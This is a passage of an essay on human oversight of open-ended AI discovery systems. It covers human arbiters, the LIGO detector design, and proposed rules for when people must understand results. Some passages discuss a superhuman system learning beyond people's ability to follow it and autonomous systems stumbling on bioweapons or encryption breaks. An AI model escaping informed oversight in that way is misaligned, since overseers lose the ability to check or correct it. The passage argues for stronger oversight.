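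Researchers could measure steering by running two copies of the same system, one with human arbiters and one that selects by test results alone, and comparing their archives after a thousand rounds. If the archives differed, the researchers would still have to find out whether people had rejected valuable discoveries or worthless ones. When Secretan and colleagues removed human choice from Picbreeder, they got blobs and swirls. Krenn and Champion's own survey suggests the comparison would be difficult. They have more than 4,000 ratings of AI-generated research ideas from over 100 research group leaders, and still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting.

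### Whether the limit is a fault

Hughes and colleagues consider some of this steering desirable. They call humans the "pre-eminent" observers of an open-ended system because such systems are built to make things people value. They are also concerned about safety, since a superhuman system might keep learning from its own output after people can no longer follow it. They therefore want any such system, as a minimum requirement, to be able to "bring human observers along with it", for example by teaching them, and think researchers should not try to build a powerful system that fails this requirement.

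Herrmann and Schmidhuber, by contrast, reject human filtering altogether. They describe only what never-ending progress requires, while Hughes and colleagues also say what people ought to build. Both could be right, in which case people would have to choose between safety and some of that progress.

Keeping people in charge means losing some discoveries. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if physicists had had the AI's idea when they were building it. Sensitivity determines a detector's range, so LIGO could have covered a volume of space 33 to 52% larger. If the people in charge had rejected the "ridiculous" design because nobody could explain it, they would have caused the same loss, and a similar refusal in medicine could lead to deaths.

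Taking people out of the decision means keeping and using results without informed oversight. An engineer who installs a chip she can't explain knows how it performed in her tests, but she may not be able to predict when it will fail. Krenn and Champion mention worse possibilities, such as an autonomous system accidentally discovering an easily reproducible bioweapon or a way to break modern encryption. A good score would not reveal the danger unless somebody had tested for it, just as the detector scores did not reveal the heat noise. Hughes and colleagues also warn against letting undesirable artifacts become entrenched while people are still learning about them. Entrenchment becomes harder to avoid once thousands of later results depend on an artifact.

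Indirect tests reduce the number of lost discoveries, but they improve oversight much less. Someone who approves a design only because it scored well has not meaningfully supervised it, even though the records will show that a person made the decision. The safety case for human arbiters therefore needs something like premise (2) as a rule for what people should do, even if it is false as a description of what they can do. On this view, people can judge a result worth keeping without understanding it, but they should not let a powerful system build on it until they understand it at least partly.

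Such a rule could be stricter in some fields than in others. Letting a system build on a formally checked lemma is fairly safe, and insisting on an explanation would hold back much of mathematics. An unexplained detector design can do little harm in a simulator, so physicists could let the system develop it further and ask for an explanation only before they build it. Knowing how to make a modified virus may already be dangerous, so a person should probably step in before the system goes any further, even at the risk of losing a vaccine. But postponing an explanation can make it harder to get. By the time someone wants to build the detector, its design may rest on hundreds of other unexplained designs, and the arbiter will have to work through those too or rely on the test results after all.
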